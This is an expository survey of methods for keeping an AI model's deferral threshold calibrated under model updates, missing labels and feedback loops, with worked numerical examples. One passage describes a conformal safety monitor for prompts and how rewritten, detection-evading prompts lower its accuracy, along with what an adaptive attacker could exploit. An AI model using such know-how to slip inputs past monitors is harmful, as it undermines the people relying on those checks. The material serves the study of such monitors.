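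Sheng and Lu propose keeping the old version of a model as a fallback for cases where the new one has probably become worse, but those cases are hard to recognise. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, adding a comparison of the probabilities that the two versions assign to the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely improved on the best one.

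### When the provider changes the model unannounced

People who use a model through an API (an interface to the provider's servers) may not know when it has been updated. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) warns that some providers can change the weights or the way they run a model without publishing a fixed version number. Others offer a named version that is supposed to stay the same, but users have no practical way to verify this. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a changed system prompt for xAI's chatbot Grok reached users of X three times in 2025. xAI blamed two of these incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

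Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap test for such changes. It repeatedly sends the model a single letter, "x", and records the probabilities of the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares their averages from two periods. It then checks whether the difference is larger than when the same records are shuffled between the periods. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks of GPT-4.1 would cost about 14 cents a year.

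A study that monitored 189 model endpoints from ten providers for more than four months found annualized rates of 2.2 likely changes per endpoint at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If a user expects to keep a threshold for a year, the model it was set for may therefore change before the year ends.

Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities that the test needs, but a user whose scores come from token probabilities already has this access. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) is about detecting changes with as few tokens as possible when users have no special access to the model.

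The threshold may still be valid after an alarm from such a test, since the change may be too small to matter. The user can find out by rerunning the calibration inputs and computing a new threshold, and can defer all cases or switch to another calibrated model in the meantime. With a fixed answer key, this could take less than an hour. Some errors will still occur before the alarm. If the robot handled 200 requests an hour and the provider made the change from the earlier example just after an hourly check, there would be about 35 extra errors before the next check.

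Users who run an open-weight model on their own hardware control its version and every setting, which rules out unannounced changes by the provider. They then have to keep those settings fixed themselves, including the numerical format and temperature that caused the failures in the audit.

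## Learning a threshold when deferrals decide which outcomes are seen

Rerunning old questions can show that the model has changed, but detecting a change in the right answers takes new outcomes. Most systems record only some of these outcomes, and which ones they record often depends on the threshold, because acting and deferring produce different information.

### Two patterns of missing outcomes

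A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives two similar examples. A court learns whether a defendant stays out of trouble before trial only if it releases them, and an employer learns how well a candidate works only after hiring them. Such data have selective labels, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes from a 2017 study of bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists cases in medical testing, child welfare and wildlife conservation.

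Deferral can reverse the pattern, so that the operator sees the outcome only if the system does not act. Nobody looks again at a receipt that the expenses system approves, but when the system defers, an accountant supplies the right decision. Content moderation works similarly. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) points out that human moderators review only the posts that an algorithm passes to them.

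Both patterns are versions of the apple tasting problem, which *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) traces to papers by Helmbold and colleagues from 1992 and 2000. A learner in a packaging plant looks at apples one by one and decides whether to taste each. Only tasting reveals whether an apple is rotten. Granting a loan is the lender's equivalent of tasting, and deferring is the expenses system's equivalent.

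Recalibrating on only the visible cases gives the wrong threshold in both patterns. The lender grants loans where its model is confident, so the true outcomes it sees tend to have low scores, and a threshold computed from them is too low for applicants in general. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) calls recalibrating on accepted cases alone the naive solution. The accountant sees the doubtful receipts, whose true answers tend to have high scores, so a threshold computed from them is too high.

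The two patterns also differ in which mistakes last. If the lender wrongly concludes that florists default, it turns them all away and never sees one repay, but its bad loans soon show up as defaults. In the expenses system, the operator discovers unnecessary deferrals, but if the model is confidently wrong about some kind of receipt, the system acts on all of them and the errors stay hidden.

### Why unlabelled actions loosen the threshold

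Adaptive conformal inference needs an outcome for every case. An operator who sees no outcomes for actions might count every action as correct. With an alpha of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, each action then raises the working rate by 0.0005.

Suppose the expenses system acts on 700 of 1,000 receipts and gets 70 of the 700 wrong. If the operator knew about all 70 errors, the updates from these actions would cancel out. If the operator instead counts the errors as successes, the updates raise the working rate by 0.35, from 0.1 to 0.45, and the threshold falls from the 90th percentile of the calibration scores to the 55th. The system then defers less often, so the operator sees fewer labels and the working rate keeps rising.

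The labels from deferred receipts don't stop this. A set that leads to a deferral normally contains both possible decisions, so its label counts as a success whichever decision is correct. Leaving the unlabelled actions out of the update would only slow the rise.

The working rate stops rising and settles when the threshold is so low that about 10% of receipts get an empty set. Each empty set goes to a human and counts as an error. The system acts on the other 90%. Its recorded error rate is on target, but that figure includes none of its wrong actions.

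*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trap for a language model that either answers a query or defers it to an expert. If the first few labels make the model look reliable at some confidence level, the system stops deferring at that level and gets no more labels that could correct the estimate.

### Deferring until there is enough evidence

Saketos and colleagues avoid this problem by using a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy. Their method, KL-PBD, samples 20 answers to each query and groups queries by how many answers agree. For each group, it computes a lower confidence bound on accuracy from the expert labels so far. It defers if the expected loss from an error at that accuracy exceeds the loss from using the expert's time, including delays to later queries. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, nine right answers out of ten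 give a lower bound of only about 15%, and 90 out of 100 give about 68%.

Pessimism helps here because deferring produces labels. A lender would need the opposite bias, granting some loans to applicants about whom it knows little.

The researchers tested KL-PBD on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical exam questions, using two small Qwen models. They measured regret, the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the true accuracies. The version using plain averages instead of lower bounds fell into the trap. On the medical questions, the smaller model was right only 68% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A rule that treated the level of agreement as the probability of being correct had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of KL-PBD on these questions.

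The method uses a pessimistic lower bound on each group's accuracy to guard against an unlucky early sample, but it assumes that accuracy within each group never changes. Once a group's lower bound is high enough, the system answers those queries itself and stops receiving labels for them, so it would not detect a later drop in accuracy.

Learning only from deferred cases also requires extra deferrals. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, compare a learner that sees labels only when it defers with the rule that, in hindsight, defers least while making no mistakes. Over T cases, the learner can limit its mistakes to T^μ by making about T^(1−μ) more deferrals than that rule, where μ is a number between 0 and 1 that the user picks. They prove that this trade-off is the best possible. Over 10,000 cases, it allows about 100 mistakes with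 100 extra deferrals, or 10 mistakes with 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

### Checking a random share of the actions

An operator can keep collecting labels by having a human check some of the actions at random. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) describes one of Helmbold's algorithms, which similarly tastes a random selection of the apples it would otherwise leave untasted. Randomness isn't always necessary in theory. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that a deterministic taster can learn any class of rules that is learnable with full labels in the easiest setting. But random checks make it simple to estimate how many errors the operator hasn't seen.

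If the operator checks 5% of the 700 actions, that gives about 35 labels. Each checked action stands for 20, so four errors among the 35 suggest about 80 errors overall, or 11% of actions. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each observation this way, by one over its chance of being seen. It is correct on average, but with 35 labels and a true error rate of 10%, its standard error is about 5 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point takes about 900 labels, or 18,000 actions at the same checking rate.

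#### Adding the weights to the update

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, build this weight into the threshold update. Applied to the working rate, the rule after a labelled case is

new rate = old rate + (gamma/p) × (alpha − err),

where p is the probability that the operator sees the label. Without a label, the rate doesn't change. With a gamma of 0.005 and a p of 0.05, a checked error lowers the rate by 0.09 and a checked success raises it by 0.01. Averaged over the random checks, the change per case is the same as with full labels. Deferred cases always get a label, so their p is 1 and they keep the ordinary step.

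The weights matter most after a sudden change. In the earlier example, the working rate had risen to 0.5 when the new travel policy made the model confidently wrong about every receipt.

| Labels for actions | Wrong receipts before the system defers one |
|---|---|
| All | 112 |
| 5%, weighted | about 120 on average |
| 5%, unweighted | about 2,240 on average |
| None, counted as correct | no limit |

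With weights, six checked errors make the threshold infinite. The sixth comes after 120 receipts on average, with a standard deviation of about 48 receipts.

The large steps can also cause needless deferrals in stable conditions. Errors in two successive checks push the working rate from 0.1 to −0.08, and the system then defers everything. Each deferral raises the rate by only 0.0005, so the rate takes about 160 deferrals to return to 0.

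The long-run guarantee still holds on average. If the operator checks 5% of actions, the same calculation as for full labels shows that the expected error rate is within 200/T of alpha after T cases, compared with 181/T when every label is visible. *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading* (2025) states its version of the guarantee over the random choice of which labels arrive. In a single deployment, the checks can miss many of the errors by chance. Over 700 actions with a 10% error rate, this chance variation alone can easily shift the number of errors by 35 in either direction.

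#### What the weights require

The probability of checking an action must be known and above zero, and it can't depend on whether the action was right. Complaints don't meet these conditions. If half of the wrongly rejected employees complain and nobody writes in about a correct decision, every labeled decision is an error. The operator could estimate the number of wrong rejections by counting each complaint twice, but would have to know that half of wrong rejections lead to a complaint. Wrong approvals would still produce no complaints.

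The probability of checking a receipt may depend on the input. An operator could check 20% of receipts for large amounts and 2% of those for small ones, weighting the checked receipts by 5 and 50 respectively. This gives more information about the costliest errors, but a single error on a small receipt, with its weight of 50, then has a large effect on the threshold.

Sometimes differences between decision-makers can take the place of random checks. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that one judge might release a defendant whom another would detain. If defendants are randomly assigned to judges, the lenient judge's cases provide information about the kinds of people whom the strict judge never releases. An operator could similarly run two copies of a system with different thresholds and assign cases to them at random.

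#### Tests with few labels

Zhao and colleagues tested their weighted update on forecasts of Amazon's share price, with a coverage target of 90% and a 10% chance of seeing each true price. The update kept coverage close to the target with tight intervals at small and medium step sizes. At the largest step size, it had similar coverage to an unweighted update but much wider intervals.

They also used the update on a robot arm that learned from a person to wipe away a drawn line with a sponge. The robot asked for help when its prediction intervals were wide. When they were narrow, the person still stepped in with a low probability. After the person switched from a straight wipe to a zigzag, the intervals widened, and the robot asked for help more often than a robot that measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several models. It therefore learned the new movement faster. *Mirror Online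 Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) extends the approach to use prior knowledge about the scores and adds a regret guarantee to the long-run guarantee.

### Methods for different kinds of feedback

Other methods change how the system learns its threshold instead of adding weights to the existing update. They treat candidate thresholds like the slot machines in a bandit problem, where a gambler chooses which machine to play and sees only that machine's payout.

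| Method | What it observes | What it assumes about the cases |
|---|---|---|
| SPS | Whether each set missed, and the right answer if it didn't | Independent draws from one distribution |
| OCP-Unlock+ | The same | Nothing; cases may depend on the method's past choices |
| ExAUL | Whether an answer was right, only if the system answered | Nothing; cases may depend on the method's past choices |
| OCPQ | The right answer, only if the system asks instead of predicting | Nothing, except that the sequence is fixed in advance |

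SPS and OCP-Unlock+ require feedback after every case on whether the prediction set missed the true outcome, so neither works for an expenses system whose actions nobody reviews. ExAUL works when outcomes are observed only for cases the system acts on, and OCPQ when they are observed only for cases it defers.

#### Right answers seen only inside the set

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, consider a search tool that returns a list of documents. If the right document is on the list, the user picks it. If not, the user reports only that it is missing, so its score stays unknown. This is called semi-bandit feedback.

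Discarding the misses lowers the threshold. If a threshold covers 90% of cases and the operator recomputes it from the scores that remain visible, the new threshold covers 90% of those cases, or 81% of the total. Repeating this on fresh data lowers coverage to 73% and then 66%.

Ge and colleagues' method, SPS, starts with full sets and lowers the threshold as evidence accumulates. It records each miss as if its score equalled the current threshold, which is accurate enough because the method uses only the share of scores that are too high, not their exact values. It also adds an allowance for sampling error and never raises the threshold. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold stays at or above its ideal value throughout the deployment, which is a much stronger guarantee than a correct long-run average. The regret grows roughly with the square root of T.

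To be this safe, the method must start cautiously and stay cautious for a long time. In a deployment of 10,000 cases with a 90% coverage target, the sampling allowance exceeds 10 percentage points until about case 921, so every earlier case gets a full set. The allowance is still 3 points at the end, so the method targets an error rate of about 7% instead of 10%.

The researchers tested the methods on 10,000 cases each of image classification, document search and setting minimum prices in auctions. SPS met the 90% target in all three and never set its threshold too low. Adaptive conformal inference missed the target in all three when it added only the visible scores to its calibration data. An update with shrinking steps also met the target but approached it more slowly.

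Because SPS can't raise its threshold, it can't respond when cases get harder. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) keeps the same feedback but drops the assumption of stable data. Its method, OCP-Unlock+, draws a threshold at random for each case, favouring those that have done well. One result can give information about many thresholds, since a set that misses the right answer would also have missed it at any lower threshold.

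On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with a scoring rule that changed over time, OCP-Unlock+ approached its 15% target error rate about as well as a method that saw every label, but its prediction sets were larger. On the airfoil data, after the mix of inputs changed, it stayed below its target error rate but gave wide intervals, while SPS became less reliable. These experiments are better evidence than the theorem, because at the size of the ImageNet test, one term of the theorem's bound alone allows more than 35 percentage points of excess error, and another term depends on the errors the method makes.

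#### Feedback only on answers given

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, study a language model that either answers or declines. Users give its answers a thumbs up or down. The paper's method, ExAUL, controls the error rate per action, which is the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

ExAUL learns a cut-off on the model's confidence in its answer. If the model answers with a confidence of 0.8 and the user gives a thumbs down, every cut-off up to 0.8 would have led to the same wrong answer, so ExAUL penalises all of them. If it declines, it would also have declined with any other cut-off above the model's confidence. ExAUL draws its cut-off at random and penalises declining slightly, so unlike the lender who rejects all florists, it keeps answering some doubtful questions and getting feedback on them.

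The excess of wrong answers over the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as it does with full feedback, but the constants are large. With 1,000 candidate cut-offs and 30,000 questions, half of which the system answers, the bound allows an excess of about 14 percentage points at 95% confidence.

In one test, a second model played a user who asked GPT-5.4 about a series of text passages, with a target of 10% wrong answers. After 15,000 questions, ExAUL had reached about 11%, compared with about 19% when the model answered everything. In another test, Lee and colleagues mixed easier questions from TriviaQA with harder ones from Natural Questions, again with a 10% target and 60,000 questions in all. The share of GPT-5.4's answers that were wrong rose from 7.0% when 20% of the questions were hard to 13.8% when 80% were. The error rate on the harder questions stayed between about 16% and 21%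 in every mix, because the method controls only the average over the whole stream.

A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, supplied the feedback in the question-answering tests. It agreed with human judgements on 91.7% of a sample, so its disagreements were nearly as frequent as the errors the method was supposed to limit.

#### Labels only when the system asks

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the hardest setting, in which nobody ever evaluates a prediction that the system acts on. For each case, the paper's method, OCPQ, either outputs a prediction set or requests the correct label. It makes these requests at random, with probability 1/T^(1/3) in a deployment of T cases, or about 5% for 8,000 cases. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that case, and OCPQ weights that result by one over the probability of a request.

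Expected coverage is at least the target minus (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3), where M is the number of candidate thresholds and T is the number of cases. With 32 thresholds, this allows a shortfall of 22 percentage points over 10,000 cases and 4.7 over a million. This coverage counts every question to the human as an error, so coverage among the sets the system outputs is at least as high. Halving the shortfall takes eight times as many cases, whereas with full labels it usually takes four times as many. Skalse and colleagues prove that no method can make regret grow more slowly than T^(2/3) with this feedback. They also show that choosing when to ask, for example by asking more often about doubtful inputs, can't improve the worst-case guarantee, though it may help in practice.

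They tested OCPQ as a safety monitor that sorts prompts to a language model into 13 kinds of risk and one safe class. The underlying classifier correctly labeled 78.5% of ordinary prompts but only 59.1% of prompts rewritten to evade detection. On the rewritten prompts, coverage was 77.6% with eight candidate thresholds and 72.1% with 64, against a target of 75%. Going from eight thresholds to 64 cut the average prediction set from 5.75 classes to 2.99. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller sets at the same coverage, but the difference was modest considering that OCPQ received only about 5% of the labels.

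Even the sets from the finer choice contained about three classes on average, so a monitor that acts only on single-class sets would still defer many of these prompts. The guarantee covers an attacker who knows the classifier and the algorithm, but only if the attacker fixes the whole sequence of prompts in advance, without adapting later prompts to which earlier ones got through.

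## When the threshold changes the cases the system receives

Random checks can recover labels that would otherwise be missing, but they can't stop users from changing what they ask for. If users find out which requests the system passes to a human, they may reword those requests or stop sending them, which would leave the threshold calibrated on cases the system no longer receives.

Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a shift endogenous if it results from decisions based on the model, and exogenous if it has an outside cause. For a hospital, an ageing population is an exogenous shift, while a triage system that affects when patients arrive causes an endogenous one. Some endogenous shifts confirm the model's predictions, as when doctors withdraw treatment from a patient predicted to die and the patient then dies. Others make the predictions wrong, as when a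 readmission warning leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. None of this requires deliberate manipulation, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out.

### A loop that settles and one that doesn't

Suppose an office assistant handles jobs such as booking travel, and forwards requests to a colleague when it is unsure. The colleague takes a day to reply. Users soon notice that the assistant forwards vague or complicated requests. Some add the missing details, some split complicated requests into simple ones, and some do the job themselves instead. All three reactions leave the assistant with easier requests, so the scores of the true answers fall.

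The threshold falls too at the next monthly recalibration, and the assistant defers less. Users then have less reason to be careful, so they start making vague and complicated requests again. The scores rise, and the following recalibration raises the threshold again.

Some evidence suggests that users stop using a system that declines their requests. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates. Replies that declined a task without attempting it were associated with at least as large a drop in engagement as errors were, and students who had to keep revising their prompts were more likely to stop using the tool. Both findings are correlations in a small group.

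Whether the assistant's threshold settles depends on how strongly users react to it. Suppose a threshold of 0.60 is in balance, meaning it gives a 10% error rate on the requests users send while it is in force. Each month, the operator switches to the threshold that would have given 10% errors the month before. If the current threshold is 0.10 too high, the next one is 0.05 too low when users react weakly and 0.10 too low when they react strongly. The table assumes that the scores of true answers are spread evenly from 0 to a maximum that depends on how careful users are.

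| Month | Threshold, weak reaction | Errors | Threshold, strong reaction | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 21% | 0.50 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 4% | 0.70 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.59 | 13% | 0.50 | 36% |
| 5 | 0.61 | 9% | 0.70 | 0% |

If the reaction is weak, the threshold approaches 0.60 and the error rate approaches 10%. If it is strong, both alternate forever, and the error rate averages 18% because it can't fall below 0% in a cautious month to offset the next month's 36%. The operator sees every true answer in this example, so missing labels don't cause the failure.

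Rewording can also make the threshold keep rising instead of alternating. Users may learn that a confident tone gets a request through even if it adds no information. The assistant then becomes confidently wrong more often, which raises the scores of the true answers and therefore the threshold. As the assistant defers more, users try even harder to sound confident. If each rise in the threshold leads to another at least as large, the assistant ends up deferring everything.

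### Performative prediction and stable points

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining on those cases gives new parameters, which produce another distribution. A stable point is a model that is already the best one for the cases it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. The assistant's stable point is 0.60.

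Some systems have no stable point. In one example, the outcome is always 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so with repeated retraining the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Even if a stable point exists, it may not be the best choice, since another model might lead to easier cases.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the distribution is not too sensitive to the model. Sensitivity here means how far the distribution can move per unit of change in the model.

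An operator can sometimes stabilize an alternating loop by moving only part of the way to each new threshold. In the strong version of the assistant's loop, moving halfway from 0.70 to 0.50 lands exactly on 0.60. Partial steps only slow a loop that climbs to full sets.

Two rounds of retraining may also be enough to calculate the stable point. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows how to do this when outcomes are the sum of a fixed signal and a multiple of the current prediction. The assistant's thresholds follow the same kind of linear rule, so the calculation works for them too. The strong loop goes from 0.70 to 0.50 and back to 0.70. The second change is −1 times the first, which gives a stable point of (0.50 + 1 × 0.70)/(1 + 1) = 0.60, although the loop never reaches it. Hardt warns that the calculation fails if the strength of the reaction changes over time. For strong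 positive feedback, he proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining converge to a rescaled version of the fixed signal.

Users may also need time to react. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always leads to the same distribution. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the distribution depend on the population's current state as well as the model, so some groups can adapt faster than others. If half of the assistant's users take three months to notice a new threshold, a monthly recalibration uses data that reflect a mixture of old and new habits.

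In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) study such a loop among simulated vehicles. One vehicle predicts where the others will go and keeps a safety distance equal to a conformal threshold on its prediction errors. The first calibration data come from drives without that distance. Once the vehicle keeps it, the others move differently, so the data no longer represent their behavior. The method collects new drives under the current threshold, moves the threshold most of the way to the value recalculated from those drives, and repeats this until the threshold barely changes. It provably converges if the threshold's sensitivity to the driving data times the data's sensitivity to the threshold is below 1.

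| Vehicles | Method | Positions outside the predicted region | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (target 15%) | One calibration | 0.3% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 96.5% |
| Two | Repeated, with retraining | 4.1% | 97.0% |
| Three (target 10%) | One calibration | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Three | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Repeated, with retraining | 7.1% | 97.0% |

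A single calibration was far too cautious with two vehicles, sometimes leaving them deadlocked, and far too lax with three vehicles that all kept conformal safety distances. With three vehicles and no retraining, repeated calibration met its stopping rule after four rounds, but the threshold started to move again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds. A threshold that has stopped changing may therefore not be stable.

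### How strong feedback limits the guarantee

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask what a conformal method can guarantee once retraining has reached a stable point. They use a number, L, to measure how sensitive the cases are to the predictor. For any two predictors, the probability of any event differs between the cases they bring about by at most L times the distance between the predictors. An error is one such event, so L also limits how much the error rate can change.

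They illustrate L with a bank that grants loans to applicants whose credit score, between 0 and 1, reaches a cut-off. A loan changes the borrower's chance of repaying, perhaps by providing money in an emergency or by adding to their debts. Moving the cut-off changes outcomes only for applicants whose decision flips, so L is the effect of a loan multiplied by the density of applicants near the cut-off. If a loan changes the chance of repayment by 20 percentage points and the density near the cut-off is twice what it would be if scores were evenly spread, L is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Moving the cut-off by 0.05 then flips at most 10% of decisions and changes the probability of any event by at most 2 points. If the density were five times that of an even spread, L would be 1.

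#### When L is at least 1

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the sensitivity L is 1 or more, no method using a finite amount of data can guarantee both the target coverage and an informative prediction set in every environment with that sensitivity.

The proof uses two environments with yes-or-no outcomes. For example, the chance of a yes might be 0.1 percentage points above the current forecast in the first environment and 0.1 below it in the second, within limits of 0.1% and 99.9%. A sample of 100 cases is too small to tell the two apart reliably. But each retraining moves the forecast a little further up in the first environment and down in the second, so the stable points are 99.9% and 0.1%. An informative prediction set has to contain just one answer, and the right one is yes in the first environment and no in the second. A larger sample would be enough to distinguish this pair, but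 for any sample size there is another pair whose difference is too small to detect reliably.

This is a worst-case result. L measures how strongly the cases respond but not in which direction, so a particular loop with L above 1 may still settle.

#### When L is below 1

If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible but requires more data than it would without feedback. Suppose the chance of a yes at the same forecast is 1 point higher in one environment than in another. If L is 0.9, this raises the next forecast by 1 point, which adds another 0.9 points to the outcomes, then 0.81, and so on. The stable points of the two environments are therefore 10 points apart (1/(1 − 0.9)). The operator has to measure outcomes ten times as precisely as without feedback, which takes 100 times as much data.

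In general, the data requirement grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − L)². One method from Mahrous and Di Pietro achieves this factor if the loss function is smooth and curved enough. Their more general method may need a factor of 1/(1 − L)³.

| L | Growth in data, well-behaved loss | Growth in data, general method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 1,000 |

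These factors leave out constants and logarithms. In a simulation with L between 0 and 0.7, bringing the error rate within 2 points of its target took roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases. That is about 200 cases without feedback and 525 at an L of 0.5. The increase is 2.6-fold instead of fourfold because the constant 97 doesn't depend on L.

Both methods retrain repeatedly and then set the threshold from fresh cases collected under the final predictor. For well-behaved losses, the final predictor is an average of the later versions, which reduces noise. If it is within a distance d of the stable point, coverage at the stable point is at least 1 − alpha − L × d. On real credit data with simulated manipulation by applicants, coverage with a threshold computed from old data fell well below 90% as the manipulation grew stronger. The new method kept coverage close to 90%, but with wider prediction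 intervals.

In this theory, the cases respond to the predictor, and the final threshold is set afterwards. The office assistant's users respond to the threshold itself, so a new threshold would change their requests again. For the theory to cover the assistant, the threshold would have to count as part of the predictor, and the last recalibration would have to leave the threshold almost unchanged.

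Mahrous and Di Pietro advise operators to estimate L before full deployment, for example in pilots. If L is 1 or more, they recommend making decisions depend less on predictions instead of collecting more data. For the assistant, faster answers from colleagues might also help, because users would have less reason to avoid deferrals. However, a pilot measures the response only near the settings it tries, and L has to hold for every pair of predictors.

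### Loosening the threshold in small steps

Cases collected under one threshold can be a poor guide to what would happen under another. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) analyses people who can change how they appear to a classifier without changing their true qualifications. Suppose applicants' true merit is spread evenly from −2 to 2, everyone above 0 deserves approval, and anyone can inflate their apparent merit by up to one point. If the system approves everyone whose apparent merit is at least 0 and never defers, applicants between −1 and 0 raise their apparent merit to 0, and the system wrongly approves a quarter of all applicants.

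Now suppose the system approves only at an apparent merit of 1 or more and defers between −1 and 1. Deserving applicants between 0 and 1 inflate their apparent merit to 1 and get approved. Undeserving ones can't reach 1, so they don't try. Deferral therefore improves the cases the system receives, and the system makes no errors.

If an operator who wants to defer less lowers the approval cut-off to 0.5, applicants with merit between −0.5 and 0 can reach it, and the system wrongly approves 12.5% of all applicants. The data collected before the change would make it look safe, because no undeserving applicant in them shows an apparent merit above 0.

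Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, make an allowance for such reactions. Their procedure starts with a threshold that is certain to be safe, such as sending every case to a human, and loosens it in steps. Each new threshold has to satisfy

measured error + sampling allowance + tau × step ≤ target.

The measured error is the error rate the new threshold would have had on the latest cases. The last term accounts for how people will react to the new threshold, and the user chooses its tau.

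In the example, lowering the approval cut-off by 0.1 adds 2.5 points of error, so tau must be at least 0.25. With a target of 5% and a sampling allowance of 1 point, the first step can be at most 0.16, which lowers the cut-off from 1 to 0.84. The true error rate is now 4%. When this error shows up in fresh cases, adding the sampling allowance brings the total to the 5% target, so the procedure stops.

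The procedure never tightens the threshold, so the threshold can't alternate as the assistant's did. This also means the procedure can't correct the threshold if an outside change later makes it too loose.

The guarantee has two parts, which hold together with a probability that the user chooses. Every threshold along the way meets the target, and the final one is not too cautious, since its error rate is at most a chosen margin below the target. This requires several assumptions:

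- A safe starting threshold exists, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss on a given case.
- The distribution of losses moves by at most gamma for each unit of change in the threshold, and tau is at least gamma.
- Each round provides enough fresh, independent cases that reflect people's reaction to the current threshold.

Operators usually don't know gamma. Li and colleagues suggest estimating gamma's likely range from knowledge of the application and then choosing a high enough tau. If there are too few cases to guarantee the chosen margin, the procedure keeps the safe starting threshold.

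The test used credit data with equal numbers of borrowers who did and did not fall seriously behind on payments. The system approved applications automatically or flagged them for human review. The limit on bad automatic approvals was 30% of all applications, which is lax because approving everyone would give 50%. Simulated applicants could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 if that got them approved.

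With 2,000 cases per round, the procedure controlled the error as guaranteed when tau was at least gamma, which was at most 1.38. The final error also stayed within the limit for some smaller values of tau, including 0.5, so the theoretical requirement was stricter than necessary in this simulation. A larger tau led to smaller steps and more rounds. A second test limited the average of the worst 10% of losses in more realistic data, where only 6.4% of borrowers fell seriously behind. It used 10,000 cases per round because most cases had no loss and so gave no information about the threshold.

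### Letting a trusted policy limit a new one

The allowance for people's reactions is a guess, but an agent can calculate the part of a shift that comes from its own choices. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, so when the policy changes, the agent can compare the old and new probabilities. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to limit how far a new policy may depart from a trusted old one.

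Their method caps the likelihood ratio, which here is the new policy's probability of taking an action divided by the old policy's. If the ratio exceeds the cap, the method reduces the action's probability to the cap times its old probability. It then rescales all the probabilities so they add up to 1. The table shows this for an assistant handling an email.

| Action | Old policy | New policy | Cap of 2 | Cap of 10 |
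|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user what to write | 70% | 20% | 38% | 33% |
| Draft a reply for approval | 29% | 30% | 58% | 50% |
| Send a reply without asking | 1% | 50% | 4% | 17% |

The method chooses the cap by starting close to the old policy and raising the cap step by step. For each value, it estimates the average loss by weighting the old cases by their likelihood ratios and adding an allowance for the highest possible loss on the next case. It stops before the estimate exceeds the target. The search starts near the old policy because the loss may rise and fall as the cap increases, so a search from the other end could stop at a policy far from the old one whose estimated loss happened to be low.

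The guarantee holds for a finite number of calibration cases. If losses range from 0 to B, the average loss is at most

alpha + max(alpha, B − alpha) × epsilon,

where epsilon measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one calibration case replaces another. With an alpha of 0.1, a B of 1 and an epsilon of 0.05, the limit is 14.5%. The theorem assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments use approximations.

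Prinster and colleagues report three main experiments:

1. The first removed doubtful claims from GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions. It used the same kind of search to set a cut-off on confidence, without changing a policy. The share of false claims among those that remained stayed at or below every target tested, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.
2. The second let a model choose its own training examples from data on robot arms, airfoils and people's use of healthcare. At most 20% of its choices were supposed to break a constraint. The method met this limit while the model's predictions improved, and in some cases they became more accurate than without a limit.
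3. The third used a small language model to improve artificial sequences that mimic problems in protein design. Without a limit, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

The third experiment shows that a limit can help the search, but hardly any deployed agent could be allowed to fail 60% of the time.

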